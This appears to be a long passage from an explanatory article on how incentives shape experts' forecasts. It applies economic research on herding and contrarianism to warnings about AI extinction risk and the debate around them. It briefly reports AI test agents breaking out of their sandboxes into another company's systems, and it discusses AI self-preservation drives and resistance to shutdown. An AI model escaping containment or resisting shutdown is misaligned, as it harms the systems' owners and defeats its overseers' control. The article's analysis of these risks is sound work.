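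This weakens the common idea that people reveal their true beliefs when they answer anonymously. Anonymity removes the reward for a striking answer, but it doesn't make people reconsider a figure they have already given in public. An economist who has spent the autumn telling clients to expect a recession would have to keep two forecasts in mind to give the survey a different answer. An AI researcher with a well-known p(doom) might likewise repeat it in an anonymous survey.

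### Telling strategy from overconfidence

In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) start from the recycling of forecasts and say they have direct evidence of it. If forecasters send the Philadelphia survey their public figures, any strategy behind those figures will affect the survey data too. The survey has about 40 participants each quarter and, unlike the *Business Week* data, lets researchers follow each one over time.

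Their test distinguishes news that every forecaster sees, such as last quarter's average forecast, which the survey publishes, from news that only one forecaster has, such as a change in her own model. Forecasters who want to herd will give too much weight to the shared news, because everyone else is using it, while those who want to stand out will give it too little and rely more on their own. So Gemmi and Valchev checked whether a forecaster's errors could be predicted from how far the published average had been above or below her previous forecast, after allowing for how much she had since revised that forecast.

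For all 15 variables examined, forecasters' errors could be predicted from the published average, in the direction of standing out. When the average forecast of real growth three quarters ahead was one point above a forecaster's previous figure, growth tended to come in 0.57 points above her new forecast, whatever revision she had made. She would have been more accurate if she had moved closer to the others. For most variables, forecasters also overreacted to the rest of their information. Forecasters who simply overreact to all news would not underreact to the average while overreacting to everything else.

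A forecaster who overrates her own research would show the same pattern, though, because she too would neglect what everyone else knows. To separate strategy from overconfidence, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve. The staff write these for internal use in setting interest rates, and the public sees them only after five years, so the staff have little reputation to gain from them. Most of the pattern disappeared. For real growth, the figure fell from 0.57 to 0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

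This is the best evidence that forecasters' errors come partly from incentives, but it isn't conclusive. The Federal Reserve produces one forecast at a time while the survey has dozens, so the estimates for its staff are much rougher and could miss a real bias. The staff still neglect the shared news in their forecasts of consumer prices and government spending. Economists at a central bank may also differ from consultants in training and temperament, as well as in what they gain from being noticed.

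Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the true spread of forecasters' beliefs is 20 to 80 percent smaller than the spread of their published forecasts. If they are right, forecasters disagree less than surveys suggest, but the average forecast is more accurate than the average of their honest beliefs would be, as in the contest model. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and the estimates depend on the assumption that forecasters are rational and want to stand out.

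### Stock analysts and their careers

Companies report their earnings within months of analysts' forecasts, which makes analysts' strategies easier to study. The results conflict, according to a review by Marinovic and colleagues. Chen and Jiang (2005) tested whether an analyst's distance from the consensus helped predict his error, which it should not if he is honest. They found anti-herding, meaning that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) used a simpler test. If an honest analyst forecasts earnings above the consensus, the company should still beat his forecast about half the time. If his forecast is higher than his evidence warrants, the company will fall short of it more often than not. They also found anti-herding.

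Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) looked at recommendations to buy or sell shares instead. Share prices moved more when a recommendation was further from the consensus, as they would if investors thought that analysts usually stayed close to the consensus and left it only for a strong reason. The findings may be compatible. Anyone can soon compare an earnings forecast with the actual earnings, so analysts can compete to be the most accurate. A recommendation to buy has no set date on which it proves right or wrong, and if the share falls, an analyst who recommended what everyone else did has made the same mistake as the others.

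There is also evidence that stock analysts are rewarded for leaning one way, an incentive the contest lacks. Hong and Kubik (2003) found that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate analysts without one. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) studied mergers between brokerage houses, which left fewer analysts competing with one another, and found that bias increased.

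Forecasters' boldness also varies with career stage. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) and Clement and Tse (2005) found that experienced analysts herd less than inexperienced ones. Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economists in the *Business Week* survey made more extreme forecasts. His earlier work also found unconventional forecasts among economists whose firms carried their own names. The findings on age and experience support Avery and Chevalier's (1999) suggestion that professionals grow bolder with age as they become surer of their ability, and go against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that younger professionals are bolder.

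It is less clear whether older forecasters are bold because they know more. Clement and Tse found that analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed with the herd, but Lamont found that established economists' extreme forecasts were less accurate. Clarke and Subramanian (2006) may explain the disagreement. They found that analysts with very good or very bad records were bolder than those with middling records. The good analysts may be bold because they know more, and the bad ones because they have little left to lose.

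Olsen (1996) found that analysts herded more when the future was more uncertain, and Krishnan, Lim and Zhou (2006) found that they herded more in forecasts that looked further ahead. Yoon's model predicts the reverse. If other experts behave like these analysts, they should be most reluctant to depart from the consensus when questions are distant and uncertain.

### What audiences reward in the laboratory

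Field data never show what a forecaster privately knows, but an experimenter can give people private information and observe what they do with it. In Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*, some participants made reports, and their payoff depended on how well informed other participants judged them to be. These judges saw the report and then the true answer. The experimenters varied how uncertain the answer was beforehand and what the judges believed about the reporters' honesty.

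Reporters told the truth more often when the answer was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and also when judges believed they were honest. But many told the truth even when they would have gained by misreporting, so the theory overstated the effect of reputation. Unexpectedly, the judges also had trouble working out the reporters' strategy and gave too much credit to reports that matched the outcome, as though accurate reports were always honest.

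This mistake helped the reporters to be honest, because someone who expects to be judged on whether her report comes true has little reason to disguise what she knows. The experiment suggests that wanting a reputation for accuracy distorts what people say less in practice than in the models, at least when the audience soon learns the answer.

### Why the person who called the crash is often a poor forecaster

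Judging people by whether they were right can mislead, because audiences remember some successes far better than others. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event is likely to be a poor forecaster on average across a wide range of questions.

The argument is that extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who takes this into account discounts any sign that one is coming and seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to signals or trust their instincts predict extreme events much more often, and so correctly predict more of them.

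The previous section's example, in which public and private information are equally precise, shows how strong the effect can be. An honest forecaster halves her signal, while a reckless colleague publishes his unchanged. His expected squared error is 1.0, twice hers. But in a rare year when growth is three points above expectations, he has a 38 percent chance of having forecast it to within half a point, and she has a 2 percent chance. If half of all forecasters were like him and half were like her, about 94 percent of those who forecast the boom that accurately would be reckless.

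That conclusion depends on the mix of forecasters in the field. Another forecaster, equally honest but with research errors only a third as large, would have come within half a point about 74 percent of the time. A correct extreme forecast can therefore be a sign of either bad judgement or excellent information, and it suggests bad judgement only where reckless forecasters greatly outnumber exceptionally well-informed ones.

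Denrell and Fang found that economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey did exaggerate. About 50 economists took part every six months, and Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 (Keohane 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average. The economists who were best at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record.

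Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of Hanmi Financial, raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 while others were lowering theirs. He had visited a jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its 250-dollar jeans and concluded that people must have money to spend. He came first in a survey of forecasters, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

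Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, with the same result. Marotta On Money's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), which reprints part of an interview with Denrell, reports that people whose wild bets succeeded were remembered for those successes, although on average they were the worst predictors. Denrell told the interviewer that the wild predictions came from participants who were comfortable with risk and with not conforming. The experiments matter because the survey covers only three years and a few dozen economists, so one or two eccentrics could have shaped its result.

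Denrell and Fang's finding concerns the audience, which awards the contest's prizes for one success and doesn't check the rest of the record. They don't show that bold forecasters misreport their beliefs. The reckless colleague in the example believes his forecast, and Sohn may have thought that expensive jeans were a guide to inflation. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a study of how to evaluate forecasts of extreme events, adds that if people assess forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one, because nobody counts the years in which the prediction failed.

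Keohane applies this to the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession and became famous when both happened. Roubini then predicted that oil would stay below 40 dollars a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year near 80. He also expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600, but it closed above 1,100. Only a complete count of his forecasts would show whether he is a good forecaster, because a critic's selection of his failures is no fairer than a selection of his successes. Even a poor overall record would not make his 2006 warning less correct.

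### Least drama in climate science

The strongest case that experts understate danger comes from climate research. In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) answer the charge that climate scientists are alarmists by comparing projections with what later happened. They found that the scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic finding seem suspect even to the person who made it. Excessive caution is safer for a scientist's reputation than a false alarm, which looks emotional or political.

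One of their cases is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse would raise sea levels by metres. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The report said this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice, because researchers didn't understand the process well enough to quantify it. But a reader who saw only the range would have thought 59 centimetres was close to the worst case, which many of the scientists involved did not believe.

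Most of the evidence, however, compares projections with outcomes. It shows that the projections were too low, but not whether the scientists privately expected worse. They may have been sincerely cautious. The ice sheet is a better example of understatement because the authors knew about a danger that their headline figure omitted.

There was also no general pattern of predicting too little for global temperature, the quantity that climate scientists understand best. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed, and fourteen did after the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

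The climate scientists' caution and the economists' boldness fit the same theory, because the two groups are rewarded differently. *Business Week* printed a photograph of the economist whose forecast came closest. By contrast, hundreds of scientists write an IPCC report together, have to agree on its wording, and share the blame if it proves alarmist. No single author can win a prize for having been right alone, so little offsets their wish to look sound.

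## Does the wish to stand out lead to alarm about AI in particular?

The wish to stand out can push an expert towards alarm about AI or towards reassurance, depending on what the audience already expects to hear. The contest that seems to drive American growth forecasters explains little about warnings of extinction, because it rewards only people whom events have proved right. Experts can get attention before events settle the question, whether they warn of extinction or doubt it.

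### A prize that nobody can collect

Marinovic and colleagues assume that everyone eventually learns the outcome and that the audience then rewards the forecasters. Growth forecasters wait about a year for that reward, but a researcher who warns of a mid-century catastrophe waits decades. Someone who discounts future rewards by 5 percent a year would value one thirty years away at less than a quarter of its size.

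If the forecasting contest is taken literally, a prediction of human extinction would win nothing, however few others made it, because nobody would be left to award the prize. A prediction of survival could win at least a small share. A forecaster who cared only about winning would therefore predict survival even if she thought extinction likely.

Warnings given as probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a listener finds them equally credible. If the ten years pass safely, the listener should favour the second expert by only about 52 to 48, because the second had given survival a 99 percent chance and the first had given it 90 percent. Only forecasts close to certainty run a serious risk of being discredited. An expert who had predicted a 99 percent chance of extinction would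 lose nearly all credibility if people survived.

The idea that forecasters exaggerate to stand out fits smaller AI events better than human extinction, because someone would be left to give them credit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who had predicted that AI would escape its developers' control could claim credit for being right. But there is no official measure of loss of control, as there is of economic growth, and experts still dispute whether the break-in was an example of it.

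The contest also predicts that people will avoid a position once others have taken it, but Coxon's former colleagues did the opposite after his warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, joined Evan Hubinger in supporting Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Anyone hoping to be the only one who was right would have kept quiet or named a different number. The researchers may have agreed with Coxon or wanted to stand by a colleague.

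### Rewards at the moment of speaking

The theories disagree about what experts will say when their audience can never check a forecast and can judge only the statement itself. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who cared only about reputation would in that case all repeat the consensus, because departing from it could expose errors in their private information. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers also face an audience that doesn't check outcomes, yet they exaggerate.

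In the models, experts who don't know how good their own information is tend to herd, while those who know tend to exaggerate. Most forecasters learn how good they are from their past errors, but nobody has a record of extinction forecasts to learn from, which would favour herding. However, people can feel sure of their judgement without a record, and many listeners take confidence for knowledge. The model in which experts exaggerate therefore seems closer to a television interview about AI, though no experiment has tested either model on warnings about AI.

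Geoffrey Hinton is a counterexample to Prendergast and Stole's other prediction, that people will later cling to their first position. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, was decades away and now expected it sooner. News coverage included his change of mind, which didn't visibly harm his standing. He is one person with an unusually secure reputation, so the prediction may still hold for less famous people.

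Under the Rolodex hypothesis, an economist who always predicts a slump benefits when journalists call, whether or not the slump comes. Coxon's post likewise drew more than 100 million views within days, long before anyone could know what AI would do by the end of the decade. But a sincere warning draws as many views as an exaggerated one, so we can't tell from the size of the audience whether the post was sincere or exaggerated.

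### Standing apart from whom?

The wish to stand out, or anti-herding, can lead an expert to overstate or understate the risk of AI, depending on what the audience expects. Suppose a researcher privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. If newspaper readers expect informed people to say 1 percent, she can stand out by saying 15. At a workshop where everyone expects 30 percent, she can stand out by saying 5. If she wanted to conform, she would instead go below 10 in the newspaper and above 10 at the workshop, so an alarming statement could come from either motive.

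The expectations of different groups of AI experts do seem to differ this much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A newcomer to a safety team who said the risks were overstated would contradict almost everyone there, while the same remark would sound normal in an ordinary engineering department.

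These averages are rough. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and at most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The differences also need not come from social pressure. Many respondents outside the safety field had barely heard of its main arguments, so the groups may honestly disagree because they have read different things. People who are already worried are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

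Online, one statement can reach several audiences. Hubinger's post probably didn't surprise his colleagues at Anthropic, but it surprised millions of other people. He could have been conforming to his colleagues' views while contradicting most other people's, and he could also have been saying what he believes. We can't tell his motive from his distance from public opinion unless we know whose approval he wanted.

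### How the public's expectations moved

In early 2023, few people expected an expert to tell a general audience that AI might kill everyone. Lichtenberg places the claim mostly outside the "Overton window", the range of positions that people can safely hold in politics, although some AI researchers had discussed it for years. That May, leaders of AI companies and prominent scientists made the idea more respectable by signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

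Public attention didn't rise steadily with later warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon's post followed in September. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

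Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Opinion polls show that a majority of Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, largely over issues such as electricity prices, so by September many people were ready to believe bad news about the industry. He also draws on the idea of an availability cascade, developed by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it because it seems plausible. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the reaction to Coxon's warning doesn't make it any more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

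View counts are a poor measure of opinion, and none of these figures shows what probability the public expects an expert to name. But Axios reports that millions of people learned that week that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Even people who rejected the estimates now had reason to expect a researcher to give one. A p(doom) of 10 percent therefore surprised a general audience less in October 2026 than in early 2023. Someone who wanted to surprise that audience could name a much higher figure or call the whole idea nonsense.

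### The rewards for calling it a fantasy

Several well-known people did call it nonsense that autumn. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse and said that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, since most of their predictions have been wrong. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, called the existential risks "all hype" while warning that AI threatened financial stability. Such articles clearly have an audience, as warnings do, but that doesn't show that either writer misstated his beliefs.

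Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientist on this side. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view of the attack on Hugging Face. He says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked and got out because their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were badly designed. On this account, the incident was an ordinary, preventable security failure. A French news article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, describes his broader argument that today's language models don't understand the world, that the urge to dominate comes from biology, not intelligence, and that engineers can build AI to pursue goals within fixed limits.

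His critics can accept the first part of this and still worry, because if companies keep building insecure sandboxes, more capable agents will keep getting out of them, whether or not they want anything. The second part is more contested. Many safety researchers think that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, even without a biological urge to survive, because it couldn't achieve the goal once switched off. In Field's survey, about half of the experts expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation.

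LeCun gains from his position in two ways. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are both deeply worried about AI, so he is the only "godfather of AI" reporters can call for a dissenting view. He also competes with the leading laboratories. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" that he expects to replace language models, so he benefits if people think those laboratories are on the wrong path. But he held these views while he worked at Meta, so the new company can't be their source. Meta, however, also had an interest in the public staying calm about AI.

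Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is harder to classify. He signed an open letter in the spring of 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, but didn't sign the statement on extinction a couple of months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people at the laboratories believe but doubts that they have expertise beyond their technical work. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would need a way to kill every person, and that he has never seen anyone who expects extinction explain convincingly how it would do this. He thinks they underestimate people and know little about how wars work.

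Marcus also doubts that such a machine is close. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* includes a list he drew up in summer 2025 of language models' weaknesses, such as making things up, failing at simple instructions like following the rules of chess, and struggling with unfamiliar situations. Some of this list no longer holds. He wrote that he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention, and a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. His argument about how extinction would happen doesn't depend on the list and remains serious.

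Marcus has gained standing through his scepticism. He testified to the US Senate in May 2023 alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and CNBC has interviewed him about the industry's finances. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommended him as a "highly respected" critic. Yet he doesn't take the most contrarian position. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. Someone who wanted only to oppose the alarm would have little reason to concede so much.

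### Forecasting a crash

The contest incentive applies more directly to predictions that the AI industry will collapse, because share prices are public and the audience will be alive to see the result. Marcus warned in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he reminded readers of that warning in November 2026, as technology shares fell. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, also points out that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble".

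Marcus can fairly claim credit for the Oracle prediction, but his 2023 warning is harder to judge. Martin (2026), in *تراجع حمى الذكاء الاصطناعي في الأسواق*, a column on fading enthusiasm for AI in financial markets, puts the peak value of the chipmaker Nvidia at almost 5.7 trillion dollars, reached in October 2026. An investor who sold Nvidia shares in response to Marcus's first warning would have missed more than three years of gains. As with the economists who predicted extreme events, we can learn little about a forecaster from one striking success without the rest of his record.

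Predicting a crash also became less distinctive as more people did it. Far fewer people were predicting one in 2023, when Marcus did. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025, expects an AI bust to weaken the economy before November 2028, according to *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst* in Tom's Guide. The date makes his forecast easy to check, but if he is right, he will share the credit with many others.

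A crash in AI investment wouldn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction. Gensler compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, all of which changed the world after investors lost money on them. Audiences may still treat someone who predicted the crash as an authority on whether AI is dangerous, which would reward sceptics for being right about a different question.

### Why the average can rise when nobody favours alarm

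Contrarians can raise the average estimate of a small probability even if they are equally common on both sides, because the estimate has much more room to rise than to fall. With growth forecasts they cancel each other out, because a forecast can be too high or too low by the same amount.

The following example is original to this article and uses invented numbers. It measures probabilities by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

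$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 5 percent has log-odds of about −2.94. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the contest formula can apply to them.

Suppose the consensus is 5 percent. A worried expert has private evidence that points to 50 percent, which is 2.94 above the consensus in log-odds. An unworried expert has evidence that points equally far below it, to about 0.3 percent. Both think their evidence is as reliable as the consensus, so they give their evidence a weight of one half and arrive at private beliefs of 18.7 and 1.2 percent. In a pure contest, they would give it a weight of 0.618. If they cared much more about looking accurate, as in the earlier case where θ was 0.75, the weight would be 0.207.

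| What the experts want | Worried expert says | Unworried expert says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to be honest | 18.7% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| To win a contest | 24.5% | 0.85% | 12.7% |
| Mainly to look accurate | 8.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The contest moves both experts' estimates away from the consensus by the same distance in log-odds. The worried expert's estimate rises by almost 6 percentage points while the unworried expert's falls by about a third of a point, so the average rises from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. The incentive in this example does not favor either direction, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that experts gain by sounding alarmed. Herding lowers the average and makes the group look calmer than it is.

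The result depends on the consensus being low. If it were 95 percent, the same contest would lower the average from about 90 to 87 percent, and the experts would seem to be playing down the danger. The result also depends on people exaggerating equally in log-odds. If each expert moved by the same number of percentage points, the average wouldn't change. No one could hold this contest, because nobody will ever observe the true log-odds of extinction, but the arithmetic would be the same for any reward that pushed experts equally far from the consensus on this scale.

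The median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is less sensitive to this effect. If a third expert had evidence that matched the consensus, the median would be 5 percent in every row of the table. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability would also give 5 percent each time.

Exaggeration by sceptics barely changes an average of percentages. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun's estimate as 0 percent, which is only five points from 5 percent but infinitely far from it in log-odds. If the unworried expert in the contest had said zero instead of 0.85 percent, the average would have fallen only from 12.7 to 12.3 percent.

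## What do researchers and campaigners gain or lose by warning about AI?

People who warn about AI can gain attention, donations and standing among their peers, but they can also lose shares or a job by doing so. Wanting to stand out doesn't by itself favour alarm, so the incentive to exaggerate depends partly on whether news readers, donors or fellow researchers reward alarm more than reassurance.

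### Do frightening claims win more attention?

The best evidence on what news readers reward comes from Upworthy, an American website that at its peak reached more people than the New York Times. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, and the site showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. Because the story was the same and the headlines were assigned at random, consistent differences in clicks must come from the wording.

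In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the share of viewers who clicked by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. These changes are relative, and the average headline drew clicks from 1.39 percent of viewers, so one more negative word would bring about 142 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 139. Those three extra clicks would help a website with millions of visitors, but they give a scientist little reason to change what she says about extinction.

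Robertson and colleagues also registered a prediction, before they saw the data, that words associated with fear would attract clicks. Those words slightly reduced clicks, while words associated with sadness increased them. A headline about AI may therefore get slightly more clicks for being negative but slightly fewer for being frightening. However, the method counts words, so it can't measure how startling a claim is, and Upworthy's readers had chosen a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news.

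Sharing an article, unlike clicking on it, tells other people something about the person who shares it. Robertson and colleagues think that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports this for negativity in general. Robertson and colleagues also found that moral words reduced clicks, but moral language seems to increase sharing. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 study of the incentives behind social psychology's gloomy view of human nature, cites evidence that anger, disgust and outrage speed up sharing among people with the same politics. Coxon's post spread through sharing, and it made a moral charge as well as a forecast, accusing two companies of gambling with people's lives.

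The finding about negative words has held up within the Upworthy data. Robertson and colleagues found it in one part of the archive and confirmed it in another, which they received only after settling on their methods. It also held when they used other lists of negative words. The evidence on fear is weaker, because the result of the one large experiment was contrary to what the researchers had predicted.

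Attention may also fade with repetition. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks in its later years, perhaps because readers had grown used to its style. If the same holds for AI, each new warning from an AI laboratory should attract less notice than the last. But Lichtenberg counts at least four notable resignations or mass statements over safety between 2023 and Coxon's post, which drew far more views than the others for which he gives figures.

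### Does a warning make the speaker seem competent?

People may believe warnings more readily than good news because wrongly doubting a warning can do more harm than wrongly believing it. If a neighbour says the berries by the river are poisonous, someone who wrongly believes her misses a meal, while someone who wrongly doubts her may die. If she says the berries taste wonderful, either mistake does little harm. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that natural selection should therefore have made people more credulous about hazards than about benefits. They found this bias in two American studies, most strongly among people who regard the world as dangerous. Samore, Fessler and colleagues note that conservatives and liberals also differ in this bias, so one audience may believe a warning more readily than another.

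People can believe a warning without admiring the person who gives it. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) tested how warnings affect the speaker's reputation in five online studies. In one study, 111 Americans read pairs of nearly identical product descriptions by two authors. One author explained that pressing control keys while installing a computer program might damage the hard disk. The other wrote that the program would check the disk's condition. When asked which author was more competent, 69 percent chose the one who mentioned the danger and 26 percent chose the other.

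The result was similar for a trek in the Amazon, where one author mentioned leeches that cause deep burns, and weaker for a stew that turns bitter if it simmers too long. Boyer and Parren then replaced the neutral author with one who mentioned a harmless drawback, such as a confusing manual. Most participants still preferred the author who mentioned a danger, so they weren't simply rewarding bad news.

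The threatening description scored higher for usefulness only when people had already read a neutral one. In another study, participants read one description and rated its usefulness before they saw the other. They rated the threatening and neutral versions almost equally, at 5.4 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants in the last study also thought that the author who mentioned the danger was a less pleasant person.

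A television debate between a worried expert and an unworried one leads viewers to compare the two, so the worried expert might seem better informed before either has given a reason. A worried expert interviewed alone would not have this advantage. A sceptic can avoid the disadvantage by naming a different danger, as Roger McNamee does when he dismisses the risk of extinction but warns about threats to financial stability.

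Boyer and Parren repeated the effect with new participants, but they ran all five studies themselves and recruited Americans through the same website each time. Their statistical test also makes the effect easier to find, because it compares each result with a one-in-three chance, although hardly anyone chose the third option, "don't know". If the test had instead assumed an even split between the two authors participants could choose, the first study's result for the stew would be unconvincing, but the results for the trek and the computer program would stand. Findings about leeches and hard disks are also weak evidence about warnings of human extinction. Boyer and Parren conjecture that graver threats would have at least as strong an effect, but they didn't test this.

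They also suggest that false warnings rarely damage a reputation, because people seldom test them. Few readers of the installation manual, for example, would press the control keys to find out what happens. Warnings of extinction are even harder to test.

### Who pays people to warn?

Organisations that campaign on extreme risks rely on donations, so they need donors to believe that the risks are serious. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made this argument in 2023. He also acknowledged that his own research grants depend on promising benefits from AI.

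His remark matters because far more researchers depend on promising benefits than on warning of catastrophe. But the two incentives aren't exact opposites. An applicant can promise that AI will improve medicine and still believe that it might end civilization. She has an incentive to leave the danger out of her application, but she doesn't need to deny it to win the grant. A campaigner has to discuss the danger because he is raising money to prevent it.

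Dietterich also objects to how some groups measure concern about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a poll by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of those who replied put the probability at 5 percent or more. Dietterich says that framing the questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

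Donors can make a field sound more worried even when every researcher reports their beliefs honestly. Suppose ten researchers honestly put the risk at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent, and a donor funds the three who are most worried. Those three average 9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for all ten. If the funding gives them more time to write and give interviews, the public will mostly hear the higher figure. This selection effect would occur whether the donor was cynical or sincerely wanted to support people who take the problem seriously.

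The pressure to agree with donors may be strong because a few of them supply much of the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, among the safety movement's most influential donors. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical account of that year's "AI panic", reports that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That figure can apply to only part of the institute's history, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens valued at about 660 million dollars in 2021.

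The sums are small compared with the money in the AI industry. Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, announced about 40 million dollars in grants for technical research on AI safety in early 2025. A few months later, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars each, though Meta replied that only a few senior people received offers on that scale. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, a September 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cites estimates that Anthropic could raise up to 100 billion dollars by selling shares to the public. Coefficient's grants would be 0.04 percent of that, and even Buterin's gift would be less than 1 percent.

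These figures aren't directly comparable, since one foundation's programme covers only part of the spending on safety and a share sale isn't a yearly budget. They do show that a machine-learning engineer who wants money would do better to join a company, whatever she thinks of the risk. They are less relevant to a campaigner who has no such offer. If a single foundation pays his salary, he answers to that foundation, even if its budget is small by Silicon Valley standards.

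Donors also want to know that their money can help, which limits how much campaigners can raise by sounding the alarm. A grant's benefit is the probability of catastrophe, *p*, multiplied by the share of it that the grant would remove. If that share is proportional to the chance of survival, 1 − *p*, the benefit is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50 percent and is the same at 90 percent as at 10. On this assumption, a campaigner who privately thinks the risk is 10 percent would raise more by exaggerating it, but one who privately thinks it is 90 percent would raise more by understating it. Real donors won't follow the formula, but few would pay to fight a disaster they thought nobody could prevent.

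People can also profit from the rules that warnings produce. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng says that someone who persuades lawmakers to burden AI developers can then sell them help with compliance. He alleges that a prominent backer of SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, had this kind of conflict of interest. Critics of such warnings have political funding too. David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he has launched his own political fund for AI.

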